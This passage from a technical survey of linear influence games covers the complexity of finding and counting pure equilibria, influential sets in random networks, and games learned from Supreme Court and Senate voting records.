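u_i(x) = x_i · (Σ_j w_ji·x_j − b_i).

The weight w_ji is player j's influence on player i, and b_i is player i's threshold. Weights can be negative, and two players can influence each other by different amounts. Player i prefers +1 if the weighted sum of the others' actions is above its threshold, prefers −1 if the sum is below, and is indifferent if they are equal. Switching actions reverses the sign of a player's payoff, so a joint action is a pure equilibrium exactly when no payoff is negative. *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (2016) uses this condition to define the equilibria. The four-player path with signed payoffs is a linear influence game in which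 every weight on a link is 1 and every threshold is 0.

The weights take up far less space than a payoff table, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the length of the table can be impractically slow relative to the length of the weights.

Linear influence games have the same pure equilibria as polymatrix games with two actions. Suppose player i earns α_ji(x_j, x_i) from its game with player j. Its choice depends only on how much more it earns from +1 than from −1:

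D_ji(x_j) = α_ji(x_j, +1) − α_ji(x_j, −1).

Since x_j has only two values, we can write D_ji as a constant plus a multiple of x_j:

D_ji(x_j) = [D_ji(+1) + D_ji(−1)]/2 + x_j·[D_ji(+1) − D_ji(−1)]/2.

Summing over j gives player i's total advantage from playing +1. In a linear influence game this advantage is 2·(Σ_j w_ji·x_j − b_i), so the two games agree if

w_ji = [D_ji(+1) − D_ji(−1)]/4 and b_i = −Σ_j [D_ji(+1) + D_ji(−1)]/4.

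For matching with zero-one payoffs, D_ji is 1 when j plays +1 and −1 when j plays −1, so the weight is 1/2 and the threshold is 0. Conversely, any linear influence game becomes a polymatrix game if we divide each player's threshold equally among its games with the other players.

The translation drops the part of a player's payoff that its own action cannot affect. It therefore preserves the equilibria and the influential sets, but not the welfare or the price of anarchy. It also does not cover every two-action graphical game. For example, no weights can describe a player who strictly prefers +1 when its two neighbours agree and −1 when they disagree.

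Holding player j at x_j lowers the threshold of every other player i by w_ji·x_j and changes nothing else. The commitment test therefore checks whether a smaller linear influence game has only one equilibrium.

### Formulas again, with two actions

The games in Gottlob and colleagues' hardness proof use three actions and payoffs that weights cannot express, so Irfan and Ortiz needed a new proof that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete for linear influence games. Their proof also reduces from 3SAT. It uses actions 0 and 1, but halving the weights and adjusting the thresholds turns such a game into an equivalent one with actions −1 and +1.

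The game has one player for each variable and one for each clause. A clause player adds up its variables with weight 1 for a plain variable and −1 for a negated one. Its threshold makes it play 1 exactly when at least one of its literals is true. A clause player at 1 has no net effect on its variables, while one at 0 pushes each of them towards the value that would make the clause true.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, all clause players play 1, the variable players are indifferent, and nobody wants to switch. If a clause player plays 0 in an equilibrium, all its literals are false, so it pushes each of its variables to switch. Only another clause player at 0 could push such a variable the other way, but that clause would already be true, so its player would play 1. The variable player therefore wants to switch, which contradicts the equilibrium. So all clause players play 1 in every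 equilibrium, and the equilibria correspond one to one to the satisfying assignments. Counting the equilibria is therefore #P-complete, even on bipartite graphs.

It is also NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which certain given players play 1. Irfan and Ortiz prove this by reduction from a problem in which exactly one of the three variables in each clause must be true. In their game, players representing variables that share a clause discourage each other from playing 1, and the player representing a clause plays 1 if any of its variable players does. Everyone playing 0 is always an equilibrium of this game, so the problem is hard even when an equilibrium is known to exist. An equilibrium in which all clause players play 1 exists exactly when the original problem has a solution.

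Adding followers makes it hard to find the equilibrium with the most players at 1. With m clauses, each clause player gets m − 1 followers who copy it. If all clause players play 1, at least m² players play 1. If any clause player plays 0, at most (m − 1)(m + 1) = m² − 1 players play 1. Deciding whether some equilibrium has at least k players at 1 is therefore NP-complete too.

### Is there a second equilibrium?

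Irfan and Ortiz prove that deciding whether exactly one equilibrium has a given set of players all playing 1 is co-NP-complete. They add one player who detects when all clause players play 1, another who detects when none do, and m² followers who play 1 if either detector does. In one obvious equilibrium, all variable and clause players play 0, so the second detector and all the followers play 1. Another equilibrium with all followers playing 1 exists only if the original problem has a solution.

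Their argument that the problem is in co-NP uses two different equilibria as a short proof that the answer is no. This does not cover the case where no equilibrium has those players at 1. The gap does not matter when testing an influential set, because the target is already known to be an equilibrium.

A simpler construction shows that the commitment test is just as hard. It adds a player s to any linear influence game with actions 0 and 1. Nobody influences s, who is always indifferent, but s has such a strong negative influence on everyone else that they all play 0 whenever s plays 1. The new game therefore has one equilibrium where s plays 1. If s plays 0, the others play the original game. With the equilibrium where s plays 1 as the target, the empty set passes the commitment test exactly when the original game has no pure equilibrium. The same is true of the test for influential sets,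 so both tests are co-NP-complete.

These results assume that the weights are known. *Complexity of fixed point counting problems in Boolean Networks* (Bridoux, Durbec and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where only the signs of the influences are known, as is common for gene networks. The problem is to decide whether some network with the given signs has at least k fixed points, or at most k. Depending on the version, its difficulty ranges from polynomial time to NEXPTIME-complete, where even a short question can have an exponentially long proof.

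### Knapsacks on a star

Counting equilibria is #P-complete even on a star, where the only links are between one central player and each of the others. Irfan and Ortiz start from the problem of counting the ways to pack a knapsack, which means counting the sets of items with total weight at most W, given item weights a_1, …, a_n and a capacity W.

The game again has actions 0 and 1, with one outer player for each item. The central player influences each outer player with weight 1, and each outer player has threshold 1. Outer player i influences the central player with weight −a_i, and the central player has threshold −W.

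If the centre played 0, every outer player would prefer 0. The sum at the centre would then be 0, which is above −W, so the centre would switch to 1. The centre therefore plays 1 in every equilibrium, which makes the outer players indifferent. Playing 1 is a best response for the centre exactly when −Σ a_i·x_i ≥ −W, that is, when the chosen items fit in the knapsack. Each way to pack the knapsack therefore gives one equilibrium.

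For example, suppose the items weigh 2, 3 and 4 and the capacity is 5. The sets that fit are the empty set, each item alone, and the items of weights 2 and 3 together, so the game has five equilibria. Finding one is trivial, since the centre can play 1 and everyone else 0.

On the same star, counting is easy if the input contains full payoff tables. The method is the one that finds the worst equilibrium on a tree, with sums in place of minima and products in place of sums. Let N_v(a, b) be the number of ways for v's subtree to be in equilibrium when v plays a and its parent plays b. Then

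N_v(a, b) = Σ N_{c_1}(a_1, a) · … · N_{c_d}(a_d, a),

where the sum is over all actions of v's children that make a a best response. On the four-player path, rooted at player 4, the counts are:

| Player | Same action as parent | Different action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

Player 4 must match player 3, which can happen in two ways for each of player 4's actions, so there are four equilibria.

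For the centre of a star, the sum has up to 2^n terms. Computing it takes time polynomial in the input size if the input contains a table of 2^(n+1) entries, but not if it contains only n weights. The difficulty comes from large weights. If all weights are whole numbers between -M and M, the algorithm can go through a player's children one at a time and record how many combinations give each total influence. A player with d neighbours has at most 2dM + 1 possible totals, so counting takes polynomial time when M is small. In particular, the greedy algorithm runs in polynomial time on any tree of players who want to match their neighbours.

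Restricting the weights or the graph makes it easier to find an equilibrium, but in general it does not make counting easier:

| Linear influence game | Does a pure equilibrium exist? | Finding one | Counting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| no restriction | NP-complete | NP-hard | #P-complete |
| tree | O(nd) time | O(nd) time | #P-complete |
| no negative weights | always | at most n switches | #P-complete |
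| symmetric weights | always | PLS-complete | #P-complete |

Here d is the largest number of neighbours that any player has.

### Trees

Irfan and Ortiz find an equilibrium on a tree, or show that there is none, without trying all combinations of actions by a player's children. Suppose player v plays a. Each child then has zero, one or two possible actions. If any child has none, v cannot play a. A child with one possible action must play it, and a child with two can play whichever gives v more reason to play a. If a is still not a best response, no other combination would make it one. With 50 children, this takes about 50 additions instead of checking up to 2^50 combinations.

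This shortcut does not help with counting because it finds only the most favourable combination, not how many others would also work.

On a tree, it is easy to test whether a set is influential. The test fixes the chosen players at their target actions. Then, for each remaining player in turn, it also fixes that player at the opposite of its target action and searches for an equilibrium. The set is influential exactly when all these searches fail. Each search takes O(nd) time, so the whole test takes O(n²d), even when the weights make counting equilibria #P-complete.

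The test also gives a way to find an influential set without counting equilibria. The procedure starts with all players and removes each one in turn unless the set would then stop being influential. No player can be removed from the final set, but it may be much larger than the smallest influential set.

### Influences that are never negative

When no weight is negative, the process that tests the target "everyone +1" also works with no player held fixed. Everyone starts at −1, and players switch to +1 when they strictly prefer it. Irfan and Ortiz pair this with the reverse process, in which everyone starts at +1 and players switch to −1 when they strictly prefer it. Each process ends at an equilibrium after at most n switches.

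Every equilibrium lies between these two. Let x be any equilibrium. At the start of the first process, every player at +1 also plays +1 in x. Suppose this is still true when player i strictly prefers to switch to +1. In x, at least the same players are at +1, so player i strictly prefers +1 there too and must play it. The first process therefore only moves players to +1 if they play +1 in x. The same argument with the actions reversed applies to the second process. If both processes end at the same equilibrium, it is the only one.

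This gives a commitment test for any target, including one in which some players play −1. The test holds the chosen players at their target actions and runs both processes for the rest. The set passes if and only if both processes end at the target. The test for influential sets is different because the chosen players' actions must also be best responses.

Finding the two extreme equilibria does not give the number of equilibria between them. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, prove that counting equilibria is #P-complete even if all links have weight 1 in both directions and only the thresholds differ. They also show that on a ring of n players, the number of equilibria can be as low as 2 or as high as 2^(n/3), depending on the thresholds.

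A simple pattern reaches the higher number. The actions are 0 and 1, and the ring is divided into groups of three consecutive players. In each group, the first two players want to play 1 if at least one neighbour does, and the third only if both neighbours do. The first two can keep each other at 1 or at 0, whatever the other groups do, and the third player's action follows from its neighbours' actions. Each group therefore doubles the number of equilibria, so a ring of 30 players has 1,024.

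*Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements* (Echenique, 2007) gives an algorithm that lists all the pure equilibria of such games. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) describes its basic step, which raises one player's action from the lowest equilibrium and lets the others respond. Repeating this with fewer and fewer allowed actions eventually finds all the equilibria. On the ring above, however, any method that lists them one by one takes exponential time.

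### Symmetric influences

If w_ij = w_ji for every pair of players, a single function of the joint action records everyone's incentives:

Φ(x) = Σ_(links ij) w_ij·x_i·x_j − Σ_i b_i·x_i.

When a player switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A joint action that maximizes Φ is therefore an equilibrium, since any player who could gain by switching would raise Φ further. No such Φ exists for the game built from a 3SAT formula, where the two influences on each link have opposite signs.

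An algorithm can look for an equilibrium by letting players switch whenever they gain. In a matching game with L links, weights of 1 and thresholds of 0, Φ lies between −L and L, and each switch raises it by at least 2, so there are at most L switches. With large weights, the corresponding bound can be exponential in the length of the input. Irfan and Ortiz note that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete even if all thresholds are 0. PLS is the class of problems in which the goal is to find a solution that no single small change can improve. Most researchers believe that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

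Irfan and Ortiz also found a similar function for some games with asymmetric weights. It exists if each player influences all the others equally and all influences have the same sign, although their sizes may differ from player to player.

Games with symmetric weights are also known as Hopfield nets, a model of memory in which each neuron is in one of two states and each stable state stores a pattern. Floréen and Orponen, in *On the Computational Complexity of Analyzing Hopfield Nets*, proved that counting the stable states is #P-complete and that computing how many starting states lead to a given stable state is NP-hard. The second number matters to someone who hopes the players will reach the target on their own.

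### Searching a general graph

For graphs and weights without special structure, Irfan and Ortiz search through partial joint actions and abandon one as soon as it cannot lead to an equilibrium.

The search starts with the player who influences the most others. After that, it always picks the player with the strongest influence on anyone already picked, because that player is the most likely to expose a contradiction. It tries both actions for each player.

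After each choice, the search checks every player j picked so far. The players not yet picked could add at most the sum of their absolute weights to the influence on j, or subtract at most the same amount:

highest possible influence on j = Σ_(picked k) w_kj·x_k + Σ_(other k) |w_kj|

lowest possible influence on j = Σ_(picked k) w_kj·x_k − Σ_(other k) |w_kj|

If j plays +1 and the highest possible influence is below its threshold, j can never be content, so the search drops the branch. It does the same if j plays −1 and the lowest possible influence is above the threshold.

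On the four-player path, suppose the search puts player 2 at +1 and then tries −1 for player 1. Player 1's only neighbour is at +1, so the influence on player 1 is 1, which is above its threshold of 0. The search drops this branch without trying actions for players 3 and 4.

Finally, the search uses a method called NashProp to remove actions before it tries them. Neighbouring players exchange tables of the action pairs that still seem possible. A player rules out a pair if no remaining actions of its other neighbours would make its own action a best response, and this may let other players rule out more pairs. In the example, NashProp would rule out −1 for player 1 as soon as player 2 is set to +1. Updating these tables normally takes time exponential in the number of neighbours, but in linear influence games the shortcut for trees makes the time polynomial.

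To test an influential set, the search can start with the chosen players at their target actions and stop as soon as it finds a second equilibrium. To count equilibria, it has to continue until no branches are left.

Irfan and Ortiz also divide large graphs into pieces. They look for a separator, a set of players whose removal disconnects the graph, and solve each piece together with the separator. They treat the players in the separator as indifferent when solving each piece, so that they don't miss any equilibria. They then combine solutions that agree on the separator and keep those that are equilibria of the whole game.

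For example, player 3 separates the six-player path into players 1–2 and players 4–6. Suppose player 3 plays +1. Players 1 and 2 can then play ++ or −−, and players 4, 5 and 6 can play +++, +−− or −−−, which gives six combinations. In one of these, players 2 and 4 both play −1, so player 3 would switch. This leaves five equilibria, and swapping +1 and −1 gives five more, for a total of ten, as before.

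If the separator is large, the algorithm can use a smaller one by ignoring some of the links between the pieces. It may then miss some equilibria, but every equilibrium it reports is genuine because it still checks each combination against the whole game. Restoring the ignored links step by step makes the list more complete. An incomplete list can prove that a set is not influential, if two equilibria on the list agree with the target's actions on the set, but it cannot prove that a set is influential.

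### Players who ignore their neighbours

*Equilibrium computation in discrete network games* (Leung, 2020) splits the graph at players who have a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. In a linear influence game, a player has a dominant action if the absolute value of its threshold is larger than the sum of the absolute weights of the influences on it. Such players act the same way in every equilibrium, so no influence passes through them. The rest of the graph falls into pieces that an algorithm can solve separately. If 100 players form 20 pieces of five, it checks 20 · 2^5 = 640 joint actions instead of 2^100.

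Leung studies games in which the players' tastes and the links between them are partly random. If the players influence each other weakly enough, the largest piece typically grows only in proportion to log n. Finding all the equilibria then takes about n^c steps, where c increases with the strength of the influences. In simulations with stronger influences, the running time could become exponential. Leung's method was still fast enough for two models of social influence that other economists had estimated from data.

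The same division simplifies the search for influential sets. Any equilibrium of one piece can occur together with any equilibrium of another, so the total number of equilibria is the product of the numbers for the pieces. A set is influential exactly when its members in each piece single out the target there, so we can find the smallest set for each piece by exhaustive search and combine these sets. The division does not help on the path of matching players, where all thresholds are 0 and nobody has a dominant action.

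### Estimating the number of equilibria

Physicists estimate the number of equilibria with methods they developed for disordered magnets. Ramezanpour, Realpe-Gomez and Zecchina (2011), in *Statistical physics approach to graphical games*, use belief propagation, which passes messages between neighbouring players. The message from i to j gives the relative number of equilibria in i's branch of the graph for each pair of actions of i and j. On a tree, this is the counting recurrence above with the numbers rescaled, so it is exact. On other graphs, the algorithm updates the messages until they stop changing, and the resulting estimate is usually good if short cycles are rare.

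Ramezanpour and colleagues can also weight each equilibrium by e^(βW), where W is its welfare. All equilibria count equally when β = 0, and a large β puts most of the weight on those with the highest welfare. But if β is too large, the messages may no longer converge.

If every payoff in a two-action game with n players is drawn independently at random, each player's action is a best response with probability 1/2. Each of the 2^n joint actions is then an equilibrium with probability 1/2^n, so the average number of equilibria is exactly 1 on any graph. The distribution around this average differs greatly between dense and sparse graphs. *Connectivity and equilibrium in random games* shows that if players have more than about 2·ln n neighbours on average, the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and about 37% of games have none. If they have fewer than about half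 of ln n neighbours, and the graph is not almost empty, nearly all games have none, so the few that do have equilibria must have a great many to keep the average at 1.

Ramezanpour and colleagues took random payoffs on graphs where every player has the same small number of neighbours, and swapped some of the payoffs to make one chosen joint action an equilibrium. They found that this created exponentially many other equilibria. Many separate pairs of neighbours can each switch actions together and turn the chosen equilibrium into a new one. An influential set for the chosen equilibrium must contain a member of every such pair, so its size grows in proportion to the number of players.

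In coordination games, a small change in the thresholds can have a similar effect. Dall'Asta studies large random graphs in which everyone has three neighbours. If players want to play 1 when at least one neighbour does, the only equilibria are "everyone 0" and "everyone 1". If they need at least two neighbours at 1, there are exponentially many equilibria, and the share of players at 1 can take any value.

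Suppose the target is "everyone 1". In the first case, holding one player at 1 is enough to pass the commitment test. In the second, the players on any cycle can all stay at 0, because each has two neighbours at 0, so the set must contain a player from every cycle. Removing the set's s players removes at most 3s of the graph's 3n/2 links and leaves a graph without cycles, which has fewer links than players. So 3n/2 − 3s < n − s, and s must be more than a quarter of all players.

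Belief propagation also estimates how often each player plays each action across all equilibria. The greedy algorithm next picks the player whose target action is rarest among the remaining equilibria, so one run of belief propagation can replace a separate count for every candidate. On graphs with cycles, though, the estimate is too rough to distinguish one remaining equilibrium from two, so an exact search still has to confirm that the final set is influential.

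## Influential sets in random networks and voting records

The greedy algorithm's guarantee is weak when a game has many equilibria, so its practical value depends on how well it performs on actual games. Irfan and Ortiz ran it on random networks, where they could compare the influential sets it found with the smallest possible ones, and on games learned from the votes of US Supreme Court justices and senators.

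### Random networks

Irfan and Ortiz's main experiment uses linear influence games with 25 players. Each player influences each other player with probability 1/2, and the weight is −1 with probability p and +1 otherwise. For each of nine values of p, they generated 100 games, listed all the equilibria, and compared the greedy set with the smallest one. They left out the games without an equilibrium, which were at most about 5%. The table covers five of the nine values of p.

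| p | Average number of equilibria | Average greedy set | Average smallest set | Greedy is optimal | Within one player | Within two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 13.0 | 2.57 | 2.14 | 62% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 2.47 | 2.09 | 66% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 28.8 | 3.02 | 2.48 | 51% | 95% | 100% |
| 1 | 195.0 | 4.72 | 3.95 | 37% | 87% | 99% |

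When all influences are negative, the games have 195 equilibria on average. For a game with that many, the guarantee allows the greedy set to be about six times as large as the smallest one, but the greedy sets were only about 20% larger on average. Still, one or two extra players is a lot when four would be enough, and these games are too small to show whether the gap grows with the number of players.

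The choice of weights strongly affects the number of equilibria. In another experiment, Irfan and Ortiz drew real-valued weights and thresholds at random for games with 10 to 30 players. Nearly all of these games had one or two equilibria, and some had none. Such games never need more than one influential player, so they cannot be used to test the greedy algorithm.

Irfan and Ortiz also built networks that grow as many social networks do, with each new player linking to three existing players and preferring those with many links. When all influences were negative, the number of equilibria grew exponentially as the number of players rose from 20 to 50. Small separators divide these networks well, which kept the search manageable.

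### Learning a game from votes

For a real group, somebody has to estimate the weights. In *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, Honorio and Ortiz assume that each recorded joint action is an equilibrium with probability q, and that all h equilibria are equally likely. Otherwise, the record is a random joint action from the rest:

P(x) = q/h if x is an equilibrium, and (1 − q)/(2^n − h) if it is not.

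A game has a high likelihood under this model if it has few equilibria and many of the records are among them. If every player is always indifferent, every possible outcome is an equilibrium, so the game matches every record but is useless for predicting votes.

Computing the likelihood requires counting equilibria, so Honorio and Ortiz replace it with something easier. Since no player's payoff u_i(x) is negative in an equilibrium, they choose the weights and the threshold for each player i that minimise

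(average of log(1 + e^(−u_i(x))) over all records x) + ρ·Σ_j |w_ji|.

The average is small when player i's payoff is clearly positive in most records. The other term, a penalty on the weights, sets weak influences to zero, and a larger ρ gives a sparser graph. This is logistic regression, used to predict each player's vote from everyone else's. A variant fits all the players together by minimising the average of log(1 + Σ_i e^(−u_i(x))), again with a penalty on the weights.

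### Nine justices

Irfan and Ortiz applied the joint version, with a slightly different penalty, to 971 votes by the nine justices who served together from 1994 to 2004. They coded a justice in the majority as "yes" and a dissenter as "no". Most often, the justices were unanimous, as they were in 438 votes. In the next most common pattern, with 85 votes, Scalia, Thomas, Rehnquist, O'Connor and Kennedy formed the majority and the four liberal justices (Breyer, Souter, Ginsburg and Stevens) dissented.

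In the learned game, 589 of the 971 votes are equilibria. Two justices are enough to single out a unanimous yes: either Scalia or Thomas, and one of the four liberals. A dissent by any one of the liberals is enough to single out the 5–4 vote.

These sets imply that the game has at most 10 equilibria out of 512 joint actions. If any liberal dissents, the equilibrium must be the 5–4 vote. If all four liberals and at least one of Scalia and Thomas vote yes, it must be the unanimous vote. In every other equilibrium, the liberals vote yes and both Scalia and Thomas vote no, which leaves eight possible combinations of votes for Rehnquist, O'Connor and Kennedy. The two most common patterns account for 523 of the 589 matches.

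The other 382 votes, or 39%, are noise according to the model. They include every case in which one, two or three of the liberals dissented, and every case in which a pair such as Scalia and Breyer were both in the majority but someone else dissented. Scalia and Breyer therefore voted yes together in the 438 unanimous cases and at most 382 others, so at least 438/820, or 53%, of the cases in which both voted yes were unanimous, compared with 45% of all cases.

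The noise is also unlikely to be random, because about half of the joint actions that are not equilibria have five or more dissenters, which is impossible when "yes" means being in the majority. The unexplained votes may come from cases that divided the Court along other lines.

The result that it takes two justices depends on the 66 votes that match equilibria other than the two most common patterns. A simpler game, in which the five conservative and moderate justices always vote yes and the four liberals follow one another, has only those two patterns as equilibria and matches 523 votes. Under the formula above, with the best q for each game, it has a higher likelihood than any game that matches 589 votes with four or more equilibria. In this simpler game, one liberal justice's yes vote is enough to single out unanimity.

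The coding also makes the result hard to use. A justice cannot choose to be in the majority without knowing how the others will vote, so the influential pair may help predict unanimity but does not show how to achieve it.

### A hundred senators

In the Senate games, "yes" and "no" are votes on a bill. The game for the 101st Congress (1989–1991) has 936 influences between senators and 143,601 equilibria. The game for the 110th (2007–2009) has 762 influences and 310,608 equilibria. Finding all the equilibria for the 110th took about seven hours on a desktop computer with separators and about 15 without them.

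The target was for everyone to vote yes. The greedy algorithm found a set of five senators for the 101st Congress, and Irfan and Ortiz verified that no smaller set works. None of the five were among the senators with the most links. For the 110th Congress, the algorithm found a set of six: the Democrats Kerry, Rockefeller and Lautenberg, and the Republicans Bennett, Sessions and Enzi. To get from 310,608 equilibria to one in six steps, each choice has to rule out about seven eighths of the remaining equilibria on average.

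For the 112th Congress, with votes from May 2011 to August 2012, the influential set for a unanimous yes has 10 members. The set for a unanimous no also has 10, and Reed, Crapo and DeMint are in both. Irfan and Ortiz note that the increase from six to 10 fits the common view that Congress had become more polarised.

However, the increase is weak evidence of polarisation. A greedy set can be larger than necessary, and its size depends on the list of equilibria, which varies with the learning method. Most of the games that Honorio and Ortiz learned from congressional votes had between about 100,000 and a million equilibria. A tiny change in payoffs can also change the size of the smallest set, as it does on the six-player path. To tell whether the Senate had changed, one would have to learn several games from random subsets of each Congress's votes and check whether the difference in set size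 persists.

### Breaking a filibuster

A senator can filibuster a bill, delaying it by holding the floor indefinitely. Ending a filibuster requires a cloture vote with at least 60 senators in favour. In the learned game for the 110th Congress, 15,595 equilibria (5%) have at least 60 yes votes.

Irfan and Ortiz looked for a few senators whose yes votes are compatible only with such equilibria. This relaxes the definition of an influential set, because the target is now a group of outcomes. Among the sets that work, they preferred those that allow the most desired outcomes. They also required most of one party's senators to vote yes, and they studied the opposite task of blocking cloture with a few no votes. The table compares a greedy method with exhaustive search.

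| Goal | Senators in the best set | Outcomes left by the greedy set | Outcomes left by the best set | All desired outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloture with most Democrats | 3 | 1,500 | 1,728 | 15,288 |
| Cloture with most Republicans | 3 | 40 | 138 | 10,029 |
| No cloture, despite most Democrats | 4 | 9,681 | 9,681 | 295,320 |

The greedy method has no guarantee for this problem, and in the second case it kept less than a third as many outcomes as the best set. The four senators who can block cloture are the Republicans McCain, McConnell, Coburn and Hutchison.

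One of the best sets for cloture with most Democrats is Brown, Craig and Dole. Irfan and Ortiz also tried a diffusion process, in which they held a few senators at yes, started everyone else at no, and let the rest switch to their best responses. They tested every group of up to three senators, and none produced 60 yes votes.

One group tested was Brown, Craig and Dole. With these three held at yes, the process ended with fewer than 60 yes votes, although every equilibrium in which all three vote yes has at least 60. At least one of them must therefore have preferred to vote no at that point. In the learned game, yes votes from all three reliably indicate cloture but do not cause it, so the set fails the natural equivalent of the commitment test. Reaching 60 votes through this process required holding at least four senators at yes, and only about one in 3,300 of the possible groups of four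 succeeded.

For the unanimous yes, the two approaches gave more similar answers. Irfan and Ortiz adapted a standard greedy method for diffusion, which at each step adds the senator whose yes vote leads to the most additional yes votes. For the 110th Congress, it also produced sets of six, with mostly the same members. But the diffusion method could not produce any of the sets that the original greedy algorithm could choose unless Senator Alexander of Tennessee was added. The original sets might still spread a yes vote through diffusion, because a greedy method finds only some of the sets that work. Negative influences could have made the diffusion process go on forever, but this did not happen in their tests.

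### How many records it takes

In *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games*, Ghoshal and Honorio study when logistic regression recovers the exact list of equilibria. They use the same noise model and assume that at most k others influence each player. With n players and a fixed q, a number of records proportional to k⁴·log n is enough for exact recovery. Doubling n from 100 to 200 raises this number by 15%, while doubling k multiplies it by 16. The best previous guarantee was for maximising the likelihood itself, which is NP-hard, and it required a number of records proportional to k·n³·(log n)².

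The result requires every player to have a strictly positive payoff in every equilibrium, which rules out ties. The four-player path shows why. In the equilibrium ++−−, player 2 is indifferent because the influences of players 1 and 3 cancel. If the regression estimates their weights as 0.99 and 1.01 instead of 1 and 1, player 2's payoff becomes 0.99 − 1.01 = −0.02 and the equilibrium disappears. So does −−++, and one player is then enough to single out ++++, although the true game requires two. More records reduce the error but do not remove the problem, because any error in the wrong direction, however small, has the same effect.

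Ghoshal and Honorio tested their result on random games with 10 to 20 players, in which each player had one, three or five influences of weight −1. Ties were impossible because the thresholds were 0 and each player had an odd number of influences. The regression recovered the exact list in nearly all games once the number of records exceeded a certain multiple of k²·log n.

Their bound requires more records when a larger share of them are equilibria. If the same few equilibria recur, many players always act together, and the regression cannot separate their effects. Random departures from equilibrium break up these patterns.

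The Senate records probably do not meet these conditions. The game for the 110th Congress has an average of 7.6 influences per senator, so k is at least 8 and k⁴·log n is at least about 19,000, before multiplying by the constant in the bound. The sessions that Honorio and Ortiz used had between 215 and 613 votes. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer records may be enough, but it does not guarantee that the learned list of 310,608 equilibria is correct.

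### Why votes do not determine the price of anarchy

Even with unlimited records, only a game's equilibria could be identified, because two games with the same equilibria give every record the same probability under the noise model. Knowing the equilibria is enough to find influential sets but not to compute the price of anarchy. For example, the signed and zero-one versions of the four-player path have the same equilibria but different prices of anarchy.

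The learned weights define a payoff for every player, but the ratio computed from them depends on the scale of each player's payoffs, which is arbitrary. On the path with signed payoffs, for example, the end players get 1 each in the worst equilibrium, ++−−, and the middle players get 0.

| Payoffs multiplied by 10 | Highest welfare | Welfare of ++−− | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 2 | 3 |
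| players 2 and 3 | 42 | 2 | 21 |
| players 1 and 4 | 24 | 20 | 1.2 |

The equilibria are the same in all three cases. In Irfan and Ortiz's published model of the Supreme Court, the absolute values of each justice's weights and threshold add up to 1. This scale is convenient, but it is not evidence that the justices care equally about the outcome. Votes also cannot reveal the part of a player's payoff that its own action does not affect.

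To estimate the price of anarchy, an analyst needs evidence other than voting data, such as costs in money or time that are comparable between players. If the analyst has good reason to believe that players earn zero-one payoffs for matching their neighbours, the price of anarchy is at most 2 and no voting data are needed. For senators, it is unclear what the sum of payoffs would measure.

### Are the weights causes?

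A positive weight from one senator to another means that the first senator's vote helps to predict the second's, given everyone else's votes. The first senator may persuade the second, or the two may vote alike because they represent similar states or follow the same party leader. Logistic regression cannot distinguish these explanations using final votes alone.

Honorio and Ortiz point to patterns that agree with what people know about Congress, though they do not claim to have found the true direct influences. For example, influences within a party are stronger than those between parties, which weakened from 1989 to 2010. The same patterns would appear if senators did not influence each other and the parties came to disagree about more bills.

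Individual weights can also vary with the method and the data. In one game for the 110th Congress, Honorio and Ortiz found that Hillary Clinton had very few outgoing influences, and suggested that the presidential primaries had kept the candidates busy. But in their analysis of that Congress's second session, she was among the five senators with the most direct influence.

Honorio and Ortiz tested how well the games describe new votes. For each of three sessions, they learned the games from a third of the votes, used another third to choose ρ, and computed the likelihood of the rest. They included only 20 senators per session because computing the likelihood requires counting the equilibria. The games did better than Ising models, which are standard statistical models of how pairs of variables depend on each other. This result is evidence that the equilibria capture real regularities in the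 votes, but the experiment did not test whether changing some senators' votes would change the others'.

It also does not test the influential sets. Ghoshal and Honorio write that the influential senators were strikingly similar to the "gang of six", a bipartisan group that negotiated during the 2011 debt-ceiling crisis. In their long paper, however, Irfan and Ortiz leave analyzing this group to future work. They propose to fix the six senators' votes at yes and compute what share of the remaining equilibria have at least 60 yes votes.

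A more direct check would use votes not used in the learning. One could count how often, in later votes where all six influential senators of the 110th Congress voted yes, every other senator did too. Because most unanimous votes are probably on uncontroversial bills, the fair comparison is with other bipartisan groups of six. If the influential senators' yes votes predicted unanimity no better than those groups' did, the method would have added little.

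The content of the bills may also explain many of the votes that the games fail to capture. Each game uses a single set of weights and thresholds for farm subsidies, judicial appointments and wars, although a senator may follow different colleagues on each. Honorio and Ortiz suggest letting the weights and thresholds depend on a bill's topic and on how senators' preferences change over time. Each topic would then have its own equilibria and possibly its own influential senators.

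## Fixing some players to reach a better outcome

Suppose an authority can fix the actions of k players and let the rest reach an equilibrium among themselves. The price of anarchy is then the highest welfare of any joint action divided by the lowest welfare of any outcome in which every free player plays a best response. The welfare still includes the fixed players' payoffs, but their actions need not be best responses.

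Fixing players can lower the ratio, leave it unchanged or even raise it. All three happen on the four-player path:

| Players fixed at +1 | Possible outcomes | Price of anarchy, signed | Price of anarchy, zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ++++, ++−−, −−++, −−−− | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | ++++, ++−−, +−−− | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | ++++ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | ++++, +−−+ | undefined | 3 |

Fixing player 1 rules out −−++ and −−−−, but it leaves ++−− and adds +−−−, which has the same low welfare. Fixing players 2 and 3 works because each end player must match its only neighbour. Fixing players 1 and 4 lowers the worst-case welfare because it adds the outcome +−−+. This outcome has only one matched link, so its zero-one welfare is 2, compared with 4 for the worst equilibrium without intervention. Its signed welfare is −2, which makes the ratio meaningless.

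If the target is the optimum, fixing any set of players that passes the commitment test lowers the ratio to 1. For a given set on a tree-like graph, the tables from the section on exact computation give the new ratio, with the algorithm allowing each fixed player only one action and dropping that player's best-response condition. Fixing a few players can also create a stable outcome in games that have no pure equilibrium, as in the random games of Ismaili and colleagues.

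### Fixing the best-paid players

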